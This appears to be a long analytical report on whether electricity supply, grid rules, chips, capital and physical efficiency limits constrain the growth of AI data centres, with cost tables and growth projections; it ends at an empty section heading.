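Engineers design a grid for its few busiest hours, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that used less power during those hours could connect without new power stations. Suppose a region has 100 GW of dependable capacity, and demand reaches 98 GW for a few hours a year but never exceeds 85 GW otherwise. Adding 10 GW of data centres that needed full power at all times would push the peak to 108 GW. If they cut their use to 2 GW during the busiest hours, the existing plants could supply them.

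Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University made the best-known estimate of how much extra demand US grids could meet on such terms. According to Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, they found room for 76 GW if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%. That is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44.

For an AI company, losing 22 hours of computing a year is far better than waiting several years for a connection. It might not lose any, because most data centres already have backup generators, and each interruption would last a few hours at most, which batteries could cover. Works in Progress argues that a developer can have at most two of a large site, a quick connection and guaranteed grid power.

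The 76 GW estimate describes spare capacity across most of the country, but a data centre needs spare capacity on the lines that serve it. S&P Global finds about 70 GW of surplus US generating capacity even when supply is tightest, though it says this surplus is poorly matched to the regions where companies want to build. CSIS says the country has effectively no spare capacity. S&P Global and CSIS may disagree about how much of the surplus operators must hold in reserve.

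Flexibility reduces the need for new power stations, but not for fuel. If 76 GW of data centres ran at nearly full load all year, existing plants would have to generate about 660 TWh more, or 16% of what the United States produced in 2023. Once companies had used this headroom, further growth would require new plants.

Ostrovsky says that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Part of the difficulty is technical, because a training run has to slow down across thousands of chips without losing work. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes the DCFlex consortium, in which EPRI works with electricity and technology companies on flexible data centres.

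Regulation also limits how fast data centres can get power. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees most US transmission, ordered the grid operator PJM to offer new terms to data centres built beside power plants. According to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*, a site can take whatever power the grid has to spare until the upgrades it needs are complete, or it can contract for a fixed amount of grid power and never exceed it. In June 2026 FERC told the other grid operators it regulates to justify their own rules for large users or propose new ones, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

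FERC has been less willing to let grid operators impose power cuts on large users. PJM proposed to curtail those that did not bring matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

### Whether power or chips set the pace

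CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity was the binding constraint on US computing, so more chips would not help without more power. Its main evidence was that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned, and that developers cared more about how soon they could get power than about its price. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has also said that power will limit every future data centre, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that energy supply will limit the supply of AI.

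Both men have reasons to emphasise power. Nvidia sells its newest chips partly on their energy efficiency, and OpenAI would benefit from faster permits. CSIS's demand forecast also looks high. CSIS expects that about 80 GW of new US data centres could use over 800 TWh a year, but 80 GW running constantly would use only 701 TWh. The figures are consistent only if the 80 GW excludes cooling and other overheads.

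Works in Progress agrees that electricity is the bottleneck but blames the rules for connecting to the grid. It proposes letting developers bid for faster studies, so that the most valuable projects move ahead of speculative ones. The experience of the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, provides some support for this view. ERCOT lets new power plants connect before all the grid upgrades are finished, provided they switch off when lines are overloaded, and projects move through its queue faster than through any other in the country.

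But better rules would not solve everything. ERCOT still forecasts that it will be short of power in the summer of 2028, and in 2025 PJM could not buy enough generating capacity to cover its projected demand. Delays in the queue contributed to PJM's shortfall by holding up new plants. Faster studies would let those plants go ahead, but would not increase the supply of turbines or transformers.

Epoch AI's researchers are more optimistic. Ostrovsky says the United States will probably generate enough electricity for AI, since companies that can afford the chips can usually pay for power too. This argument is stronger for AI companies than for the economy as a whole. If turbine factories are already at capacity, a higher bid changes who gets a turbine without increasing the total supply. AI companies account for only a small part of electricity demand, so they could still get what they need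 for some years by outbidding other customers.

Chips are also scarce, partly because of shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into a single unit. *The IEA Weighs in* gives a wait of one to two years for high-end memory, and the IEA expects that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* said that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

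A worldwide power shortage would eventually lead companies to order fewer chips, but Epoch AI found no such fall in sales by October 2026. Some chips may be in storage because no building with power is ready for them, but no company has published how many.

Evidence from construction sites is mixed. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that 0.3 GW was operating at Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, and that six other US sites were under construction. By November, Abilene had reached 0.824 GW. But Burke expects 50% to 60% of US data-centre projects to be late. She measures lateness against the one or two years that companies hope for, so a project finished in three years counts as late.

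AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) summarises a model by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov, who calculate that with 2024 infrastructure, US AI systems produced about 125 tokens per person per day, while the available electricity could have supported 44,500. They conclude that hardware was the limit then and that power will be the limit by 2028. The 350-fold gap is hard to believe, because AI now takes a few per cent of US electricity, and 350 times as much would exceed the country's entire supply. The token count probably leaves out much of what the chips do, including training, which makes the 2028 date uncertain too.

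Evidence from 2026 suggests that chip supply has limited the world's total AI computing more than power has, while power has largely determined where companies build and when each site opens. After 2027, power could become the tighter limit in the United States if memory makers expand production and turbines still take five years to arrive.

### Why China's electricity has not given it more AI computing

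China adds far more generating capacity than the United States. It connected 429 GW in 2024, about ten times the US figure, according to an analyst cited by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of this, and coal and gas added 54 GW. In 2025 China added 434 GW of wind and solar alone, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*.

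Those totals overstate China's advantage, because wind and solar plants produce well below their capacity on average. If they average a fifth of capacity, the 434 GW would supply about 87 GW. That is still more than the 55 GW that the world's data centres used on average in 2025, though most of the electricity goes to China's factories, homes and vehicles. In the United States, data centres would take a much larger share of any new supply. McKinsey's *Powering AI* estimates that companies there are building data centres at a rate that requires almost 30 GW of power a year.

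The US Energy Information Administration expected a record 86 GW of new US capacity in 2026, according to Live in the Future (2026). Developers may not finish all of it on time.

Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, who runs a media company covering Chinese technology, toured China's AI centres and found that people there took electricity for granted. Yet the United States accounted for almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing buildout in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

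The main reason is chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese manufacturers have not been able to replace them fully. China has cheap, plentiful electricity, so it can supply the extra power for less efficient chips more easily than the United States can. But this helps only if a company has enough of them, and making them also takes up scarce factory capacity.

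Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that six leading Chinese AI firms together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Carnegie, the largest US technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026. China's electricity would matter more if it obtained many more chips, or if US projects began to stall for lack of power.

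### Local opposition and the pauses in Texas

Local opposition to proposed data centres has become another source of delay. In Texas, both Democrats and Republicans have fought projects over grid stability, pollution from gas generators and water use during droughts, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection and to approve no more until they finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that the audit covers each project's owners, finances, water and power use, and effects on its neighbours. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, suspended its first group study of large users the same day. It also stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more permission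 to switch on.

By then ERCOT had requests for 474 GW, twice as much as in January, and about 90% of that was for data centres. The state's record demand, set on 22 July, was 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Many of the requests were weak. In September, ERCOT excluded 373 projects totalling 302 GW from the group study and conditionally gave the highest status to 204 projects totalling 66 GW, almost three-quarters of the state's record demand.

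Some of the thinning out was due to the money required to enter the study. Developers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 1 GW site, that is $50 million.

A second pause followed on 21 September, when Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that he set no end date and tied the halt to the audits. In October, campaigners found that some permits were still being issued. The agency then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications.

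Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws. The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, but nobody had publicly announced an end to the grid pause by 28 November. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later.

The pauses could affect the national supply of computing, because CSIS expects Texas and Virginia together to have 34% of US data-centre capacity in 2030. Opponents of such measures have lobbied against them and, elsewhere, have also gone to court. A Heatmap headline quoted by Faster, Please! describes lawsuits that call data-centre moratoria unconstitutional.

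Developers can also avoid the Texas grid. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the August order may not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory. Mondaq's lawyers suggested that companies in a hurry consider starting up without an ERCOT connection. Many of them would then need onsite gas turbines, which are among the things residents have been protesting against.

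## Could the price of electricity stop the growth?

Electricity prices probably won't stop the growth at any level developers are likely to face. Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of a large AI data centre, so tripling its price would raise the total by about 14%. An electricity shortage, higher interest rates, or voters who object to paying for new power stations could hurt growth far more than a high electricity price.

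### Electricity for one chip

An H100 that draws 1.4 kW, including cooling, uses 12,264 kWh if it runs all year. That costs about $980 at 8 cents per kWh, which is close to what US industry pays.

Suppose the chip costs $25,000, which is towards the low end of H100 prices when new and so makes electricity look relatively expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a complete Nvidia server costs about 1.64 times as much as its chips, and that linking servers into a cluster multiplies the cost by a further 1.23. That brings the equipment to about $50,000 per chip.

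The chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that builds AI servers, has estimated the cost of a 1 GW site using Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. He expects the site to hold 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The racks would cost $32.4 billion, leaving $14.6 billion of the $47 billion total for the building and other equipment. With 72 chips in a rack, each chip accounts for about 3.9 kW.

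Epoch AI counts 24% of the purchase price of servers and networks, and 13% of the price of buildings, as a yearly cost. These rates cover the loss of value and the return investors expect. The table applies them to both chips, using Foxconn's building cost per kilowatt.

| Yearly cost per chip | H100 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, server and network | $12,100 | $30,330 |
| Building and other equipment | $2,660 | $7,430 |
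| Electricity at 8 cents per kWh | $980 | $2,740 |
| Total | $15,740 | $40,500 |
| Electricity's share | 6% | 7% |
| Total if the power price doubles | $16,720 (+6%) | $43,240 (+7%) |
| Total if the power price triples | $17,700 (+12%) | $45,980 (+14%) |

The newer chip costs nearly three times as much to power and about two and a half times as much to own, so electricity's share of the total cost barely changes.

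### Electricity for a one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI models a typical US data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, owned by a large cloud company and powered from the grid. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to its power use, and the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average. The site therefore uses about 7.1 TWh a year. At 8.34 cents per kWh, this electricity costs $0.59 billion, out of a total yearly cost of $8.5 billion.

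Foxconn's chairman put the electricity bill higher, at $1.3 billion a year, and depreciation (the yearly loss in the equipment's value) at six times that.

| One-gigawatt site | Epoch AI | Foxconn |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.59 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Total yearly cost | $8.5 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Electricity's share | 7% | 14% |
| Total if the power price doubles | $9.1 billion (+7%) | $10.4 billion (+14%) |
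| Total if the power price triples | $9.7 billion (+14%) | $11.7 billion (+29%) |

Electricity's share of the Foxconn total is probably too high for a US site. Even running at full load all year, a 1 GW site would have to pay about 15 cents per kWh to reach a bill of $1.3 billion. The total also leaves out interest and investors' returns, since it includes only electricity and depreciation.

How long the computing equipment lasts affects the total cost more than the price of power does. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The price of electricity would have to rise 15-fold, to about $1.28 per kWh, to double the total by itself. The IEA found that the energy shock of 2026 raised wholesale prices in the European Union and Japan by a little over 30%, which would add about 2% to the cost of such a site.

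### Energy's share of training cost

Earlier estimates for training are similar. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. For hardware, they counted only the value it lost during the final training run. Energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy. AI chips accounted for 44%, the rest of the servers for 29% and the network connecting the servers for 17%.

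For four models, including GPT-4, they also estimated what developers spent on experiments and research staff. Including those costs reduced energy's share of the total to between 2% and 6%, while staff accounted for 29% to 49%. None of these figures includes the cost of the data-centre building, so energy's true share was a little lower.

As a rough check, training GPT-4 on a 22 MW cluster for 95 days would use 50 GWh, which would cost $4 million at 8 cents per kWh. This is a tenth of the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for the hardware and energy of its final training run.

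Energy's share has stayed low partly because chips have become cheaper and more efficient at similar rates. The study used a long-run trend in which a dollar buys about 38% more computation each year, and leading chips do about 40% more computation per joule each year. At the 38% rate, a 14% rise in costs would cancel about five months of progress. This would delay growth slightly, and only once unless the price of electricity kept rising.

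### Why companies pay more for earlier power

Chips lose value whether or not they are running. If a company bought the racks for Foxconn's 1 GW site and waited a year for power, ordinary accounting, which spreads the cost over six years, would put the loss at $5.4 billion. The real loss could be about $9 billion, because a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year when new chips come to offer 38% more computing per dollar.

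The loss is between 75 cents and $1.25 per kWh when spread over the 7.1 TWh the site could have used that year. A company in this position could pay about ten times the usual price for a year of temporary power and still lose less than by waiting.

Building power plants onsite is expensive but costs less than such a delay. The research firm Bernstein estimates that generators and turbines make up about 6% of a data centre's capital cost, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Tripling that spending would add about $5.6 billion to the cost of a $47 billion site, or roughly $0.7 billion a year before fuel.

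A company that expects the delay can order its chips later and avoid most of the depreciation, losing only the profit it would have made. If customers would have paid 20% more than the site's yearly cost, a year's delay would cost the company $1.7 billion, nearly three times the electricity bill. The company could still pay almost four times the normal price for power that year.

An AI company that can't meet demand may also lose customers for good. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up with demand. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* says that Microsoft had an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders it couldn't fill for lack of power. Those orders may cover several years. Stonepeak also invests in infrastructure, so it has an interest in stressing the shortage.

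The case for paying more depends on strong demand for AI. If demand fell, a company with an expensive power contract would be worse off than one that had waited. Axios notes that AI companies often have to buy computing before they know how much customers will want, and that buying too much erodes their profits.

### Cheap but indispensable

Electricity matters even if it is a small share of costs, because a data centre produces nothing without it. Cottier and colleagues, who found that energy was a small part of developers' spending, warned that developers might still struggle to secure enough power.

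The objection is right that the quantity of electricity matters, but that doesn't make the price more important. For Epoch AI's 1 GW site, a 10% rise in the price of electricity adds $59 million a year to costs. A 10% shortfall in supply idles about a tenth of the computing and wastes roughly $790 million of the site's other costs, about 13 times as much.

A higher price can make more electricity available over several years by paying for new power stations and turbine factories. Over one or two years, it mostly determines which customers get the existing supply, because queues and equipment shortages delay new plants.

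Rules sometimes prevent willing buyers from paying more. In July 2026 the grid operator PJM held an auction to secure generating capacity for the year starting in mid-2028. Regulators had capped the price at $325 per megawatt per day. PJM (2026) announced that the price had reached the cap and that the region was still 6,831 MW short of its reliability standard. At the capped price, a site with 1 GW of computing equipment would pay about $135 million a year for capacity, or 1.6% of its total yearly cost. AI companies could have paid several times that price.

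### The limit on capital

Capital is a larger cost than electricity and more likely to slow the whole industry. In late 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors paid for it.

Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy over 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Others lent $15.2 billion to build data centres for 1.43 GW of equipment. Broadcom and Google, which both profit when Anthropic uses these chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop.

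Their support made the loans cheaper. Most of the chip debt that Broadcom backs carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without its support carries 8.5%. Part of the difference arises because the lenders without that support are repaid last. If all $34.5 billion had cost 2.75 percentage points more, the extra interest would have started at about $0.95 billion a year, which is more than the annual electricity bill for Epoch AI's 1 GW site.

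Similarly, for a site built entirely with $47 billion of borrowed money, a rise in interest rates of about 1.3 percentage points costs as much as a doubling of the price of electricity. Developers should therefore worry more about losing lenders' confidence than about expensive power.

Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. The IEA finds that five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Companies can no longer fund data-centre investment from their own balance sheets alone, so its growth depends on how much outside investors expect AI to earn.

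Opinions differ on whether capital is already the main constraint. The Information calls it the primary bottleneck in an article about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out computing. Epoch AI's study supports the opposite view for the leading developers, since lenders backed Anthropic before its revenue surged. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW of equipment by 2028, which would take almost $700 billion at the price of the first deal. The same few suppliers would guarantee much of that amount, so they could face losses on many projects at once if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

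Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) is more pessimistic about the finances. It expects AI to grow from about 1% to 2% of US electricity demand by 2030, which four or five large power stations could supply, and argues that this would be too little business by far to make OpenAI and its competitors profitable. The electricity forecast looks much too low, because AI already uses a few per cent of US electricity. But even with plenty of cheap power, AI companies could fail to earn enough to repay what they borrow.

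### What other customers pay

PJM's auctions have become the main example of data centres raising other people's bills. Power plants in the region earn money both for the electricity they sell and for promising to be available at peak times. Each auction pays every plant the same price for this promise, so when new demand pushes up the price, customers pay more for existing plants as well as new ones.

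The July auction came to $16.4 billion, of which PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion total over the last four auctions. The $6.3 billion averages about $94 a year for each of the 67 million people in the region. Households would pay less than that directly, because businesses and data centres pay part of the cost, and some electricity companies avoid the auction price by owning plants or signing separate contracts.

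The $6.3 billion is less than the yearly cost of a single 1 GW AI site. AI companies could afford to cover it, so whether other customers pay depends largely on the rules for dividing the cost.

The IEA finds that data centres tend to raise electricity prices where supply is already tight and new demand requires new plants and lines. Where there is spare capacity, their steady demand can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales.

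Suppose a region's plants and grid cost $10 billion a year before fuel, and its customers use 100 TWh. Customers then pay 10 cents per kWh towards that cost. If data centres add 10 TWh and the existing system can serve them, the charge falls to 9.1 cents. If they require another $2 billion a year of plants and lines, it rises to 10.9 cents for everyone, unless the data centres pay the extra $2 billion.

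Forecasting errors add to the risk. If data centres use less power than they asked for, an electricity company may have built too much, leaving other customers to pay for unused equipment.

US evidence is mixed, as Ostrovsky explains. A 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found that states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have lower average retail prices. Several states with many data centres, including Virginia, saw smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But Virginia is in PJM's region, where wholesale prices in the first quarter of 2026 were 76% higher than a year earlier. The market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres.

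ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) blames market design for higher electricity prices, because similar growth in demand has raised them in some regions but not in others. PJM pays for capacity years ahead based on forecasts, so customers can pay for capacity meant for data centres that open late or never. Texas relies less on forecasts, and its prices rose only in line with the national average even though it has attracted many data centres. This supports ITIF's argument about forecasts, but Texas also adds power plants faster than PJM, which would hold down prices under any market design.

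### Political resistance to higher bills

Households may blame data centres for increases in electricity bills that have several causes. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) calls data centres one noticeable cause of rising bills. It reports that US electricity companies asked regulators for a record $31 billion of price rises in 2025, and that about one in six households was behind on its utility bills.

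This resistance can stop projects that would otherwise make money. The firm Data Center Watch counted at least 16 projects, together worth $64 billion, that local officials had delayed or blocked because of opposition, according to Latitude Media. At Foxconn's prices, that is about 1.4 GW of capacity if the sum includes chips, or 4.4 GW if it covers only buildings and their equipment. Either amount is small compared with the 120 GW that the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. But Latitude Media also reports that officials in several states, including Georgia and Illinois, are turning to moratoria to slow or block new data centres.

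Governments can reduce the conflict by making data centres pay for the supply they need. US government advisers recommended special electricity rates for this purpose, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. They also warned that some companies were considering sites abroad because of the long wait for power in the United States.

In August, the grid operator PJM asked federal regulators to approve a special auction to make up its capacity shortfall (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM expects that data-centre demand in its region could grow by 70 GW by 2038, and says the plan will work only if states protect their retail customers from the cost.

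## When would continued growth require the world's energy supply itself to grow?

If AI's electricity use keeps growing by half each year, as it did in 2025, AI will absorb all the growth in the world's electricity supply by about 2032. After that, AI could keep growing at that pace only if supply grew faster or other users cut back. If AI's electricity use instead follows the slower path that the IEA expects to 2030, and stays on it afterwards, it would reach the same point in the early 2040s. More efficient chips could delay this, but chip efficiency has physical limits.

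### How long a small share can grow

A small part of a large total can grow much faster than the total for a while, by taking a larger share. Suppose AI now uses a share s of the world's electricity, AI's use grows by a factor of a each year, and the total grows by a factor of g. After t years, AI's share will be s × (a/g)^t. Setting this equal to a target share S and solving for t gives:

**years to reach share S = ln(S/s) ÷ ln(a/g)**

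Our World in Data puts the electricity use of AI-focused data centres at 155 TWh in 2025. That is 0.54% of the 28,600 TWh the world consumed that year, or 0.48% of the 32,402 TWh that power stations generated, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). The calculations below start from 0.54% and assume that total electricity use grows by 3.6% a year, close to the forecast of more than 3.5% in the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026).

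If AI grows 1.5-fold a year while the total grows 3.6%, AI's share grows 1.45-fold a year (1.5 ÷ 1.036). The share has to grow about 18-fold to reach 10%, which takes 7.9 years.

| AI's growth per year | Where the rate comes from | 10% of world electricity | 50% of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | IEA projection for 2025–2030 | 15.5 years (about 2041) | 24 years (2049) |
| 1.5× | AI-focused data centres in 2025 | 7.9 years (2033) | 12 years (2037) |
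| 2.2× | Past power growth of the largest training runs | 3.9 years (2029) | 6 years (2031) |

The last row mainly shows how quickly growth in the largest training runs would have to slow, because they can't keep taking a larger share of AI's computing power.

An error in the starting share matters less than an error in the growth rate. If AI already used twice as much electricity, it would reach a 10% share less than two years sooner at 1.5-fold growth. Growth in the world's electricity supply affects the timing even less. With no supply growth, AI would take 7.2 years to reach 10%, only eight months less than in the table. Supply growth matters more for other users, who could increase their consumption by about 20% by 2033 with a growing supply but would have to cut it by almost a tenth with a flat one.

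### When AI would take all the growth

No particular share of world electricity is a hard limit for AI, but once AI's yearly increase in use exceeds the increase in total supply, other users have to consume less each year unless supply grows faster. AI reaches that point when its share of supply equals (g − 1) ÷ (a − 1), where g and a are the yearly growth factors of total supply and AI's use. If supply grows 3.6% a year and AI's use grows 1.5-fold, that share is 0.036 ÷ 0.5, or 7.2%.

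The same method works for primary energy. The IEA expects electricity demand to grow at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy demand to 2030, so 3.6% growth in electricity demand corresponds to about 1.4% growth in total energy demand. In the last column, the earlier date applies if gas plants generate all of AI's electricity, and the later date applies if solar panels do.

| AI's growth per year | Share of electricity at the threshold | AI takes all growth in electricity | AI takes all growth in energy supply |
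|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 14% | 2042 | 2041–2045 |
| 1.5× | 7.2% | 2032 | 2032–2034 |
| 2.2× | 3.0% | 2027 | 2027–2028 |

These dates assume that AI keeps growing at a constant rate until then, but at the faster rates money would probably run out first. The IEA's full report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. If AI's power use grew 1.5-fold a year, it would average about 430 GW in 2033, about 145 GW more than the year before. Even if the new sites ran at full load all the time, building them would cost $6 trillion to $7 trillion in a single year, or 5% to 6% of current annual world output. By comparison, the IEA's outlook implies spending of $3.9 trillion on all data centres over the five years to 2030.

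AI would have to make the world considerably richer, or chips much cheaper per kilowatt, before the world's energy supply limited its growth at this pace.

### Taking electricity from other uses

AI companies could outbid other customers for electricity because it is a small part of their costs. How much they could obtain this way depends on how much those customers would give up. If the world's electricity supply grew by 3.6% a year and AI used half of it in 2037, everyone else would have about 22,000 TWh, almost a quarter less than they use now.

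Much of the electricity demand that AI would displace comes from people switching from fuels to electricity. In the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, electricity use more than triples in transport by 2035 and grows by about 35% in buildings and about a quarter in industry, according to Hindustan Times. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports that electricity would rise from 23% of final energy consumption (the energy that reaches users) in 2025 to 28% or 29% in 2035 under existing and announced policies.

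Diverting this electricity could therefore increase demand for primary energy. A petrol car uses roughly three times as much energy per kilometre as an electric one. If high electricity prices led drivers to keep their petrol cars, they would continue to burn about three terawatt-hours of petrol for each terawatt-hour that went to data centres instead of electric cars. Electrification allows AI to grow while total energy use rises slowly, but it would allow less of this growth if AI's demand for electricity slowed electrification.

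### Building solar faster

Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity over the next decade, compared with 5,000 GW in the last one, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). If the new plants ran at an average of a fifth of their capacity, roughly what solar achieves, they would generate about 21,000 TWh a year. At 1.5-fold growth, AI would use 8,900 TWh in 2035, over 40% of that output. Some of the new plants will also have to replace old ones.

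Expanding electricity supply even faster would help other users a great deal, but it would only slightly delay when AI reaches a given share of the total, because AI's use would still be growing much faster, at 50% a year. If total supply grew by 6% a year instead of 3.6%, AI would reach a 10% share six months later. At 10% a year, the delay would be a year and a half.

Solar power can expand quickly in principle because a panel takes only about a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. But the faster the industry grows, the more of its energy output it has to put into making new panels. That share is about a tenth when the industry grows by 10% a year and about half when it grows by 50%.

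Sunlight is also finite. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square metre, or 122 million GW in total. AI drew an average of about 18 GW in 2025. If that grew 1.5-fold a year, it would match all the sunlight the planet absorbs in about 39 years; at 1.25-fold a year, it would take about 71. Nobody expects this to happen, but the calculation shows that growth close to these rates has to end within a lifetime, whatever the energy source.

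### How much more efficient chips can get

The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found the basic physical limit on the efficiency of computing in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

**minimum energy per bit erased = k × T × ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a little above room temperature, the minimum energy to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation at its rated peak, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit.

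Ordinary chips can't get anywhere near closing that gap. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the present technology could go. CMOS is the standard way of building digital chips from silicon transistors. They considered the two places where a chip loses most of its energy:

- **Transistors.** A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in any one operation. A practical chip also needs control circuits, so the estimate allows for up to 3,000 switches.
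- **Wires.** Each signal has to charge a wire, which takes energy in proportion to the wire's length and the square of the voltage. The energy needed per millimetre at a given voltage has barely improved since 2007, so most savings have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. Chips now run at around 0.7 volts, and the estimate assumes a floor between 0.1 and 0.6.

Combining random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of the limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and his co-authors assumed that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to get about 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit operations, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

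If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips would reach the estimated limit, a 207-fold gain, 16 years after the H100's release in late 2022, or around 2039. At the 26% rate for a wider set of chips, it would take 23 years, until about 2046. The 207-fold estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, so at the 40% rate chips would reach the limit between 11 and 21 years after the H100's release.

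If chips became 207 times as energy-efficient, the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible for 2030, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, would use about 1.1 TWh of electricity, assuming the same overheads and idle time as today. That is only three times as much as the 3 × 10^26 FLOP run described at the beginning, for almost 700 times the computation.

The 207-fold efficiency gain is modest, though, compared with exponential growth in computing. If AI's electricity use grows 1.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, its computing grows 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, computing grows 207-fold in just over seven years. Once efficiency stopped improving, electricity use would have to grow 2.1-fold a year to keep computing on the same path.

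Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing today, but Ho and colleagues also point out that once efficiency stops improving, the cost of electricity will set a minimum price for computation, however cheap chips become.

Different technology could get around the limit. The estimate leaves out chips that send signals with light or compute inside their memory, as well as reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and recovers much of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. Reversible chips could in principle go below Landauer's limit, but engineers would have to redesign circuits completely. Using 4-bit numbers would add to the efficiency gain wherever AI can work at that precision, and better algorithms could reduce the number of operations needed.

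### Data centres in orbit

Some companies propose putting AI chips on satellites, where solar panels can run almost continuously without competing with users on the ground for electricity. In a 2025 study of one such design, Project Suncatcher, Google researchers estimated that if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s, the annual cost per kilowatt of launching a satellite's power supply would be about the same as that of electricity for a data centre on Earth.

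A recent Starlink satellite weighs roughly 20 kg for each kilowatt its panels supply. At that ratio, satellites supplying 1 GW would weigh 20,000 tonnes and cost $4 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram. Spread over five years, the launch cost would be $0.8 billion a year, somewhat more than the $0.59 billion annual electricity bill of Epoch AI's 1 GW site. At $1,500 per kilogram, towards the low end of recent prices, it would be $6 billion a year. These figures exclude the cost of the satellites and the chips, which would be hard to repair in orbit.

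Even at the lower price, orbital data centres seem unlikely to have enough capacity for AI's growth for many years. To put all of AI's growth in 2033 on the 1.5-fold path into orbit, rockets would have to lift about 3 million tonnes that year, compared with a few thousand tonnes a year now. Orbital data centres may be useful sooner where permits and grid connections are the obstacle, since a company can avoid both by building in orbit.

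### AI's effect on energy demand through economic growth

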